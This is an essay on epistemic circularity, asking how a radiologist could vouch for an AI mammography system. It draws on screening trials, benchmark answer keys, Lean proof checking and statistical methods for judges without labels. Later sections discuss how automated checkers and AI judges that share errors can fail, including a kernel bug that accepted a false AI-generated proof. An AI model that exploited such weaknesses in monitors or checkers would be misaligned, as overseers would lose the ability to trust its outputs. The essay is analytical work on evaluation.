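It also seems that someone can sometimes overcome a serious doubt about a source by using that same source. Suppose a man learns that he may have taken a pill that damages recent memory in four out of five people. In 95% of those it affects, it leaves obvious gaps or contradictions. He reviews his memories of the day and finds neither. Before this check, the odds that his memory was undamaged were 1 to 4. An undamaged memory would almost certainly seem coherent, and a damaged one would seem so only 5% of the time, so the odds rise by a factor of 20, to 5 to 1. He also remembers that his doctor phoned at noon to say the pharmacy had given him a harmless pill by mistake. If the drug usually erases phone calls and hardly ever invents them, this memory should reassure him further.

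Bergmann could reply that the first step doesn't use the doubted source, because it relies on how the man's memories seem to him and not on whether they are correct. This reply is plausible for the first step but less so for the phone call, because there the man relies on his memory of what the doctor said to remove a doubt that covered that memory.

Examples of this kind suggest a more radical view, that circularity itself is never what makes reasoning bad. If reasoning is a chain of inferences, each premise must be justified before it can support anything, so a loop is a serious fault. But people might instead be looking for an equilibrium. They consider everything that bears on the question at once, including reasons for doubt and reasons for doubting those reasons, and adjust their beliefs until they fit together as well as possible. Susan Haack compares empirical beliefs to the entries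 in a crossword, which support each other but must also fit their clues.

On this approach, the juror's mistake was overlooking that an untrustworthy witness would have said the same thing, not reasoning in a circle. This fits well with the likelihood ratios that count against Roxanne and her fuel gauge. It also explains why, as *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* maintains, it can be reasonable to use a witness's detailed testimony to assess that witness. A liar has many more chances to slip up in a long story than in saying "I am honest."

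Equilibrium is less help to the department whose members all miss the same faint cancers. Their beliefs already fit together well, so they can account for the newcomer's disagreement without changing much else, and they have little independent evidence to check those beliefs against.

### Does a hospital ever ask for a voucher when nobody is in doubt?

Organisations usually seek certification because they don't know whether something is reliable. The hospital has withheld judgement about the mammogram system, so by Bergmann's rule it can't use the system's output to decide whether to trust the system. But the hospital may have no doubts about the radiologist. It probably asked her to sign because it trusted her. If nobody doubts her judgement and nobody should, she is in what Bergmann calls the benign situation. In that situation, she may use her judgement even to support a belief in its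 own reliability.

The condition that nobody *should* doubt her makes this difficult. Her skill at reading images might meet it, but her largely untested skill at judging systems probably doesn't. She and the hospital should both withhold judgement about how well she judges systems, even if neither has ever considered the question.

The difficulty is clearer in the case of Roxanne, whose fuel gauge nobody doubts. Bergmann could answer that Roxanne knows nothing about the gauge's reliability, and that people in that position should withhold judgement. That answer is right about Roxanne, but it also means that most requests for certification are not benign, because people seldom certify things whose reliability everyone already knows. Bondy thinks that people should reject circular arguments whether or not they have doubts.

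A situation can also be benign for one person and malignant for another. After a missed cancer, the review panel may seriously doubt the radiologist's judgement while she feels as sure of it as ever. Suppose she is right and there is nothing she ought to have noticed. Her circular argument might then be acceptable for her, but the panel, which asked for an answer, couldn't use it.

Disagreement can also make someone who had no doubts less confident. Lynch and Silva imagine two women who form beliefs about their surroundings in different ways. When Susan seems to see a lake, she believes there is one. When Sally has the same experience, she concludes that she is in a simulation and that there is no lake, though she always acts as if there were one. Susan supports her method with a record of its successes, but becomes less confident that it is reliable when she realises that Sally could support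 hers in the same way.

Lynch and Silva think that nobody could blame Susan for suspending judgement. But if Alston is right, her argument still justifies her belief, and she may justifiably think so. She would then be holding back from a belief she considers justified, which they regard as a blameworthy kind of hypocrisy. They conclude that Alston's view has more serious drawbacks than he realised. Bergmann might say that meeting Sally has put Susan's method in doubt. Lynch and Silva reply that Susan could have worked out beforehand that her method and a conflicting one can't both be reliable, so it isn't clear why the meeting should oblige her to suspend judgement.

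The radiologist's dispute with the newcomer is easier to settle than Susan's with Sally. Susan can't defend her senses without relying on them, whereas the radiologist and the newcomer can both wait for a biopsy.

### Trust as a default entitlement

Crispin Wright agrees with the critics that circular arguments for the reliability of our senses don't work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that nobody is justified in believing the premises of such an argument unless they already have some right to trust their senses. To avoid scepticism, he says that people have this right by default, whether or not they have evidence, and he calls it "entitlement". On this view, trusting one's senses without support is harmless, but the circular argument adds nothing.

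Wright developed the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notebooks, which compare certain propositions to the hinges of a door. Just as the hinges must stay still for the door to turn, some things must be exempt from doubt for anyone to inquire into anything. Wright thinks that refusing to take anything for granted would lead to "cognitive paralysis" rather than greater rigour. Brandom's default entitlements are different because a speaker has to defend a claim when it is properly challenged, whereas challenging a hinge would stop the whole inquiry.

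The philosopher Duncan Pritchard objects that this shows only that trusting our senses is sensible in practice, which a sceptic can accept. In 1993 Alston defended established ways of forming beliefs on similar practical grounds, but he later gave up the argument. According to the encyclopedia, Wright hasn't fully explained what is wrong with circular arguments. Once people have their entitlement, it isn't obvious why a record of successes couldn't also give them evidence.

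Wright's *Replies Part IV* has an example that helps to separate these roles. Wright imagines counting a small flock of sheep that won't keep still. Someone has told him there are fewer than 30, and he counts 28. Without that information he might not have trusted his count enough to draw any conclusion from it, but the count and the information can still support each other. So evidence too weak to provide a first reason for a belief might strengthen a reason someone already has.

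The radiologist's own readings could work in this way. Suppose an outside laboratory reports that the system finds at least 85% of cancers, and she gets 88% when she compares the system's labels with her own readings. If she isn't sure that she recognises every kind of cancer, she shouldn't sign on the basis of the 88% alone. The 88% may still add some support to the laboratory's report, since her comparison could have given 60%. How much it adds depends on whether she and the laboratory are likely to have made the same mistakes.

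### Plantinga's remark about God

Perhaps nobody should worry about lacking something that even a perfect knower would lack. In *The Wide Original Position*, part of a book on whether Christian belief is rational, Alvin Plantinga says that not even God could give a non-circular argument for the reliability of his ways of forming beliefs, because its premises would be beliefs he had formed in those same ways. If God became apprehensive about them, which Plantinga considers impossible, he would be in the same position as everyone else. Plantinga adds that a weakness affecting a necessarily omniscient being "is hardly worth worrying about". Bergmann uses the same remark, and he borrows a comparison from Sosa, in which it would be silly to complain that no saint blesses all and only those who don't bless themselves, because such a saint couldn't exist.

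The remark is persuasive about all of a thinker's faculties taken together, because nobody, not even God, would have anything left to check them with. But the panel is asking about one skill of one radiologist, which can be checked against many other sources. Radiologists, unlike an omniscient being, also make mistakes that a check could reveal.

Plantinga also recognises how little follows from a person's trust in their own faculties. He imagines people who can choose whether to keep forming beliefs through their senses. Since they already think their senses are reliable, it is rational for them to continue. But he points out that it would be equally rational for Descartes's madmen, who believed they were gourds, to keep forming beliefs as they do, given what they believe. Likewise, the radiologist's decision to keep trusting her own eye makes sense given her opinion of herself, but it doesn't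 show that the opinion is correct.

### Does the entitlement cover a specialised skill?

Wright's case for entitlement depends on our having no alternative. People who stopped trusting perception, memory and reasoning could not investigate anything, including whether to start trusting them again. A hospital that stopped trusting its radiologist's readings could still check them. It could suspend her for a month, have her images read elsewhere and compare the results with biopsies, though this would be inconvenient and expensive.

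Reading mammograms is not a basic source in Alston's sense, so neither Wright's argument nor Plantinga's is a reason to exempt it from checking. The radiologist needs evidence of her skill, though she may have acquired that evidence so long ago that she no longer remembers the cases it came from.

Some of the judgement a voucher uses may be closer to basic. She has to decide whether a sample is representative, whether an objection deserves a reply and when she has tested enough. These decisions call for general good judgement, and anyone checking hers would have to use their own. People are arguably entitled to rely on such judgement by default.

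However, everyone would have that entitlement, including the hospital's director, the patients and the manufacturer's sales staff, so it can't explain why the hospital should take the radiologist's word over theirs. Whatever makes her better placed to vouch for the system must be something she has acquired, such as knowledge of the disease or experience of how systems fail, and the hospital can reasonably ask for evidence of it.

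### Being justified and being able to show it

Alston thought people found circularity more alarming than they should because they confused being justified with the activity of justifying. A person can be justified in a belief without being able to produce an argument for it. For example, someone may have good reason to think a colleague is angry from how the colleague looks and talks, without being able to say which signs showed it. The radiologist could likewise be justified in believing that the system is good.

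Alston thinks circularity does rule out what he calls "full reflective justification". A belief would have it only if someone could show that the belief is justified, then that they are justified in each premise they used, and so on until no question is left. He argues that no belief can meet this standard. Someone trying to show that they are justified in trusting their senses, for instance, soon has to use that very claim as a premise, which is circular in the plain logical sense. He compares justifying beliefs to tying things down with rope, since one can tie down any particular belief as securely as one likes but can't also tie down every rope.

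This gives the radiologist a fair answer to a panel that keeps asking for further justification. She can't defend everything at once, and neither can the panel's members. But the panel may pick any one of her claims and ask her to defend it. If it asks how she knows the system finds faint cancers, it isn't enough for her to reply that she may be justified in thinking so.

Whether the radiologist can answer depends partly on who is listening. Lynch and Silva say that you give someone a reason only if they could recognise it as one by their own standards. They compare this with moral argument. Nobody has to justify their principles to every stranger who asks, but in a civil society people should be willing to defend them sometimes, particularly when others have to act on the outcome. Patients and doctors have to act on what she says about the system.

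Battaly (2012), in *Sosa's reflective knowledge*, lists what people lose when their support for a practice is circular. They can't show satisfactorily that the practice is reliable, distinguish reliable practices from unreliable ones, or guide themselves towards the reliable ones. A hospital deciding whether to use an AI system needs to be able to do all three.

Externalists and internalists may therefore both be describing something the hospital wants. In *Replies Part IV*, Wright suspects that no single standard for judging beliefs underlies all the others. Some standards concern how the belief came about, and others concern the awareness and intellectual conscience of the person who holds it. The hospital wants the radiologist's belief about the system to come from a reliable process, because otherwise women will come to harm. It also wants her to be able to defend that belief to people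 who don't share her confidence. For that she needs premises they accept, and if they accept the biopsy results, she can start there.

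## Can a machine be tested without relying on the voucher's judgement?

Biopsies cost money and following patients takes years, so the radiologist's quickest way to test the mammogram system is to check its answers against her own. What she learns depends on how accurate she and the system each are and whether they make the same mistakes.

### Marking a machine against a fallible judge

Suppose she and the system each label the same 1,000 images as suspicious or clear. She is right 90% of the time and the system is right 99% of the time. Their errors are independent, so among images with the same true answer, a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more and no less likely. The images then divide up like this:

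| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 891 | 9 |
| Radiologist wrong | 99 | 1 |

She and the system agree on 892 images, including one that both get wrong, since two wrong answers must match when there are only two labels. Of the 108 disagreements, 99 are her mistakes and 9 are the system's. But she treats her own labels as the ground truth, so she counts all 108 against the system and records it as 89.2% accurate. A director who knew she was right 90% of the time might conclude that the system was slightly worse than her, although it makes a tenth as many mistakes.

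A perfect system would score only 90%, because it would disagree with her about the 100 images she gets wrong. A system that copied all her mistakes would score 100%. She sides with herself in every disagreement, as in Elga's horse races, and the better the system is, the more of those disagreements she gets wrong.

Her test still has some value, because a better system gets a better score as long as the errors are independent. A system that was right 90% of the time would score 82%, so she would correctly rank it below the first.

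The ranking can go wrong when systems share her mistakes. Suppose a rival system gets 80 images wrong, all of them among the 100 she gets wrong. It agrees with her about 980 images and scores 98%, so she would choose it over a system that makes an eighth as many mistakes. This could easily happen if the rival's makers trained it on labels from radiologists who learned from the same textbook as she did.

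### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If she knew how often she was wrong, she could allow for it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for this. Suppose a human marker accepts a share *s* of the correct answers and a share *a* of the wrong ones. If the machine's true accuracy is *t*, its recorded accuracy will be

*r* = *s* × *t* + *a* × (1 − *t*).

In the example, that is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 89.2%. Rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy:

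*t* = (*r* − *a*) ÷ (*s* − *a*) = (0.892 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.99.

The correction works only if somebody has measured the marker's error rates in some other way. If the radiologist thinks she is right 95% of the time, the formula gives an accuracy of 93.6% for the system. If she thinks she is right 85% of the time, it gives 106%, which at least shows that something is wrong. The formula also assumes that she errs at the same rate whether or not the system does, so it would fail for the rival that shares her errors.

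One way to measure a marker's error rates is to slip in items whose answers are already known. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used this method to look for wrong labels in image collections for testing computer vision. On the known items, the human annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. So if this annotator rejected 20% of the labels in a collection, the corrected estimate of the share that are wrong would be 20% ÷ 0.71, or about 28%.

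The method fails when a judge can barely tell correct labels from incorrect ones. For one collection, the study also used a pair of judges who together flagged only one of the 14 labels that the annotator had rejected. Correcting for their error rates gave an estimate that 43% of the labels were wrong, with a range of 16% to 70%.

Another remedy is to take the answers from somebody else. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI system. When they scored the students against the labels that came with the public image collection, the AI's help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. An independent panel of radiologists found 23 of the images impossible to classify. When the researchers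 scored the same students' decisions on the other 27 against the panel's verdicts, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% with the AI's help, which was not significant.

The second result comes from about half as many images, so it could have lost significance even if the public labels had been perfect. But nearly half the original answer key gave definite answers to questions that a panel of specialists thought had no definite answer. The specialists also judged by eye, so their verdicts replaced one set of human readings with another, probably better one.

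### The Swedish mammography trial

A trial in Sweden went further by waiting to see which women turned out to have cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

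Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420) and 73.8% in the standard group (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could explain the difference.

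Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the same trial, that they identified the women with cancer from the regional cancer registry and patient records, and confirmed the cancers with laboratory reports on tissue from surgery or biopsies. The two-year wait matters as much as the laboratory reports, because the trial could then count cancers that no radiologist had recognised on the image. If every radiologist in the trial had missed some faint type of cancer, as in the department that missed 20 of them, the women who had it would at first have counted as healthy. But if any of them were diagnosed within two years, their cancers would then have counted as missed.

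Some dependence on the radiologists remained, because a woman without symptoms would usually have a biopsy only if somebody had called her back. A woman counted as cancer-free if everyone missed her cancer and it caused no trouble for two years. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of past mammograms, notes that breast cancer can be present long before diagnosis, so the study repeated its analysis with cancers diagnosed up to seven years after screening.

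The Swedish figures suggest that the problem is real. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group, but only 11 fewer turned up later in the AI group. The women were assigned at random, so the two groups probably had similar numbers of cancers at the start. Some of the other 65 may correspond to cancers in the standard group that were still undetected after two years. Others may have been harmless growths that would never have troubled the women. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial was not designed to measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Even when a laboratory confirms that a sample is cancer, somebody has to judge whether finding it helped the woman.

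The researchers also had to decide what would count as success. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defined it as a rate of interval cancers at most 20% higher with AI. They accepted this limit partly because AI would save work, and it did reduce the number of readings by 44%. The result passed because even the top of its margin of error was 18% higher, but it would have failed with a limit of 15%. The researchers had at least set the limit before they knew the result, so they couldn't adjust it to fit.

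The trial also tested radiologists working with the system, not the system alone. They decided whom to call back, and they knew which group each mammogram belonged to. If this knowledge led them to read the AI group's mammograms more carefully, some of the benefit may have come from that extra care.

### When the answer key is wrong

When no biopsy or registry can supply the answers, testers usually ask experts for them. This is a problem when the machine is better than the experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists who also supplied the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers adapted each problem to have a definite answer, usually a number, that would be hard to guess. They could then mark the answers automatically, without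 anyone having to judge whether a machine's reasoning looked convincing.

The best AI system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web. The researchers at first thought it had got several more wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answer was correct in every such case. If five such errors had gone unnoticed, Astra's score would have been 88% instead of 98%.

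This matches the arithmetic. Suppose a machine is right 99% of the time, its judge is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree on about 108, and the judge will be wrong in 99 of those. If the judge could settle all 108 correctly on a second look, the machine's recorded accuracy would rise from 89.2% to 99.1%. The remaining error of 0.1 points comes from the one case that both got wrong, which nobody would think to check because they agreed.

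Rechecking only the disagreements can make the test result less accurate when the expert and the system make the same mistakes. The rival system that is right about 920 images disagrees with the radiologist about 20, and she is wrong about all of them. If she rechecks those 20 and corrects her answers, she will record the rival as 100% accurate, although it is wrong about 80 images. Chandra and colleagues say that some of their experts had used AI tools when solving the problems. Their concern is that the solutions could have leaked to the companies that make the models, but using the tools could also have led an expert and a model to make the same mistake.

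The physicists could recognise their errors because they could go back through the steps of the calculation. The radiologist may not realise that she has missed a faint cancer, since looking again won't help if she has never learned to spot one.

The researchers also had to decide how to grade two questions that, they discovered after the tests, hadn't fully specified which conventions to use. They allowed the AI systems' choices, which seems fair, but they made that decision after seeing the answers. No system solved the one problem that Astra missed. That problem's solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt", so one could argue about whether it belonged in the test.

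Chandra and colleagues' requests also shaped the collection. They asked experts they knew for the hardest problems they could devise with known but unpublished answers, and advised them to publish important results instead of submitting them. They mainly received calculations that use known techniques to extend an existing result. They ran each system only once on each version of the test. If the 50 problems were a random sample of such calculations, Astra's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. The problems weren't a random sample, so a physicist who vouches for Astra on other calculations has to judge how similar those are to the test problems. Chandra and colleagues think physicists still need to choose the problems, because in their experience AI systems are poor at telling which ones are interesting.

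### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a much stricter kind of test. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that has important consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument against the rules of logic. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

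The certifiers didn't need to read the 17 million lines, which nobody could have done in a day. They didn't need to follow the argument, which would have been the equivalent of reading the mammograms, or to know how often the AI is right about mathematics. A system that usually produced nonsense would still have proved the theorem if this file passed the check. A hospital has to rely on a mammogram system's record because the system's labels don't come with proofs that a woman has cancer.

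People still have to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that if *n* is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. It is easy to write a version in Lean that looks right but lets the numbers be 0. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean will accept it as meaningful.

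The code may also prove less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of these did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had "Lean code" could easily have been misled.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to trust. Sutherland (2026) reproduces it in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, where it takes up one line. It states that wherever the zeta function equals zero, the real part of its input is ½, except at the inputs −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at 1. The line uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which specialists had examined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had presented a formal statement of the hypothesis a year earlier, so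 its writers did not tailor it to this proof. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was exactly Mathlib's statement.

Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions, and considers Axiom's proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This is close to circular, because people are using the proof to show both that the theorem is true and that they stated it correctly. But the proof is still evidence, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

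Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make a related objection in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it may change the argument to get it through the check, so a successful check doesn't show that the written proof is correct. They also prove that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully. The objection matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof, but less to someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, since people can examine a one-line statement themselves and the computer can check whatever argument the AI gave for it.

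People also have to judge whether the checking program works. Lean's official checker is a small program called the kernel, and programmers have written other checkers because separate programs are unlikely to share a mistake. This precaution failed in July 2026, when somebody used AI to produce a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about whole numbers, and both the kernel and an independent checker accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two programs had unrelated faults and the false proof exploited both.

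If each of two checkers accepted one bad proof in 1,000, and their failures were independent, only one bad proof in a million would get past both. But this assumes that mistakes in proofs are accidental. Someone who finds a fault in each checker can write a proof that gets past both. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a faulty proof that a kernel had let through. Days later, de Moura, who created Lean, reported that an AI had found several more faults in Lean's official kernel and that the independent checker caught all of them. So the second checker adds some protection.

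The people who checked the Riemann proof used several checkers, including con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem. AI wrote both con-leche and this proof under close human supervision. De Moura notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which also assumes that set theory is consistent. People therefore trust con-leche partly because of the official kernel, and then use con-leche to recheck what the official kernel has accepted.

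This circle seems fairly harmless. A fault in the official kernel would do damage only if the kernel had accepted a bad proof about con-leche and con-leche then accepted the false theorem too. Other checkers, written by other people in different programming languages, would also have to accept it. The assumption about set theory is more like one of Wright's hinges, since most mathematics already depends on it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a 1997 result that lets mathematicians translate between set theory and a logic like Lean's, if they add some axioms about very large sets.

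Even here, somebody had to interpret the results. Sutherland reports that an older version of con-leche stopped without accepting the Riemann proof because it couldn't handle one type of definition in the files, not because it had found a mistake. A newer version accepted the whole proof in about three minutes. However, anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat these checks, and dozens of people reported that the files compiled correctly.

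### Do the results carry over?

Unlike a mathematical problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, breast cancer screening varies between hospitals because the patients and scanners differ. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) lists limits that the Swedish researchers acknowledge. They tested one AI system in one country, on one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists, and didn't record the women's race or ethnicity. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that getting started is easy, since a clinic only has to add the software to its existing computer systems. It is harder to know whether the clinic will then get the same results, and Lång told ecancer that clinics should introduce AI cautiously and keep monitoring it.

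Suppose the radiologist's hospital repeats the test on its own patients. If it screens 10,000 women a year and they have cancer as often as the women in the Swedish AI group, it will see about 79 cancers from each year's screening. Even if the true sensitivity is 80%, a single year's figure could easily fall anywhere between 71% and 89%, a range wider than the difference between the two Swedish groups. The hospital would also have to wait two more years for the interval cancers before it could calculate that figure. Five years of screening would narrow the range to about 76% to 84%, but by then the manufacturer might have replaced the system with a new version.

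The hospital wants her signature before then. She can use the Swedish results, which don't depend on her own reading of mammograms, but she has to decide how far they apply to her hospital. She can easily find out whether the scanner is a different make and whether her colleagues read fewer images a year than the Swedish radiologists did. She will find it much harder to tell which of these differences would cause the system to miss cancers.

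## Can agreement among several judges show who is reliable?

The radiologist could get some evidence sooner by collecting more opinions. Suppose three judges, human or artificial, label the same mammograms, and nobody knows the right answers or how good any judge is. How often they agree can be enough to work out how accurate each one is.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody has the true answers. Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, uses it to estimate each observer's error rate, and then uses those error rates to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the figures settle. They call this a "slow but sure" way to find the best-fitting error rates. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple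 Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, are less confident, because the procedure can settle on figures that no small adjustment would improve but that aren't the best overall.

How often independent judges agree carries information about their reliability, even though grading them by their own answers looks circular. Their level of agreement can vary, whereas Roxanne's readings were bound to match her beliefs about the tank.

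### Three judges and no answer key

In the simplest case, each judge is equally accurate on images with and without cancer. Suppose two judges are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

*a* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Doubling this, subtracting 1 and rearranging gives

2*a* − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1).

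Each bracket on the right is a judge's margin, which is the share of images they get right minus the share they get wrong. The margin is 0 for a judge who tosses a coin and 0.8 for one who is right 90% of the time.

Two judges aren't enough, because there is one equation and two unknowns. If they agree on 74% of the images, they could be right 90% and 80% of the time, but one could also be perfect and the other right 74% of the time. A third judge supplies two more equations and only one more unknown. Suppose judges A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and therefore margins of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4:

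| Judges | Agreement rate | Twice the rate, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| A and C | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| B and C | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Someone who saw only the agreement rates could work backwards to each judge's margin. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.32 and dividing by 0.24 cancels out the margins of B and C and leaves the square of A's margin, which is 0.64. A's margin is therefore 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 then gives the margins of B and C.

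The calculation needs plenty of images. With 400, chance could quite easily lower the agreement between B and C from 62% to 58%, a difference of 16 images, which would raise the estimate for A from 90% to 99%. Jaffe and colleagues show that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes four times as many. They also extend the method to judges who are better at recognising cancer than at clearing healthy women, or the reverse. This requires the proportion of women with cancer. If it isn't known, they can estimate it from how three judges' answers vary together, under a stronger assumption of independence.

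### The same figures fit three terrible judges

The number 0.64 has another square root, −0.8. With that margin, A is right 10% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. A and B would still agree on 74% of the images, since they would be both right on 2% and both wrong on 72%. More images wouldn't help, because swapping all the true answers turns every good judge into a bad one without changing anything the judges wrote down.

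Somebody therefore has to assume something about the judges' reliability that the data can't show. Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half the judges do better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which tests AI models as judges, chooses between the two solutions by following the majority vote. It also examines a measure of doubt based on how evenly the votes split. This measure is zero whenever the judges are unanimous, even if they are all wrong.

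Assuming that most judges in a group do better than a coin toss requires much less trust than treating the radiologist's labels as the ground truth. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes the similarly weak assumption that one AI model, rating answers repeatedly, accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. One small model in the study satisfies this assumption, accepting about 88% of the correct answers and 79% of the incorrect ones, but a majority vote over its repeated ratings would approve most of the incorrect answers.

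A hospital might be able to rely on a fact instead of trust. If it knows that about 10 in every 1,000 screened women have cancer, it can reject the solution in which A, B and C are terrible, because that solution implies that 990 women have it. But the figure of 10 comes from biopsies and patient records, not from the judges. It also wouldn't help with a set of test images in which half show cancer.

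The weak assumption that most judges beat chance can be true overall but false on the cases that matter most. The department's members easily beat chance on the archive as a whole, but they all miss the same 20 faint cancers. On those 20, they always agree with one another and never with the newcomer. Judging from agreement alone, either the members or the newcomer could be right about all 20, and the assumption wrongly favours the members.

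### When judges make the same mistakes

The method also goes wrong if the judges' errors aren't independent. Suppose the hospital keeps A, who is right 90% of the time, and adds C and D, who are right 70% of the time and make identical mistakes because they learned from the same textbook. C and D agree on every image, and each agrees with A on 66%. The same calculation gives A a margin of 0.32 and the other two a margin of 1. It rates C and D as perfect and A, the best judge, as right only 66% of the time, because it in effect treats the pair's shared answers as correct.

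In a master's thesis on medical tests, Torrance (1994) found that when some observers tend to make the same mistakes, the method underestimates their error rates and overestimates those of any independent observers in the group. Torrance considered this bias most dangerous when a disease is rare and false alarms are common, as in many screening programmes.

Adding B as a fourth judge would reveal that something is wrong. Four judges have six agreement rates, and no set of four accuracies fits all six if the errors are independent. But the rates don't show who is sharing mistakes. At least two explanations fit them exactly:

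| Judge | Accuracy if C and D share mistakes | Accuracy if A and B share mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 66% |
| B | 80% | 62% |
| C | 70% | 100% |
| D | 70% | 100% |

Every judge beats chance in both columns, so we can't use the earlier assumption of trust to choose between the columns. Somebody would have to find out that C and D used the same textbook, or check some of the answers.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove more generally that if several AI models label the same items and their errors may depend on one another in any way, their answers are compatible with any proportion of positive cases from 0% to 100%. This is because any set of answers could be unrelated to the truth. It doesn't help to assume that positive cases get at least as many positive votes as negative cases do, because answers unrelated to the truth would satisfy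 that too.

Outside information does help. Suppose the mammogram system labels 108 of 1,000 women suspicious, and biopsies and follow-up have shown that it flags at least 90% of cancers and clears at least 90% of healthy women. By Chen and colleagues' formula, between about 9 and 120 of the women have cancer. That range is wide, but adding more judges could not have narrowed it even that far without some assumption about their errors.

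### How far do AI models share mistakes?

A hospital could assemble a group of AI judges more cheaply than a group of radiologists. Most of the recent measurements of AI judges' independence from one another come from language models answering written questions, so they apply to mammogram systems only by analogy.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

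Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore designed a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the models' accuracy. Across 130 models, the more capable ones still made more similar mistakes. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly), compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

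Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such overlap costs. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

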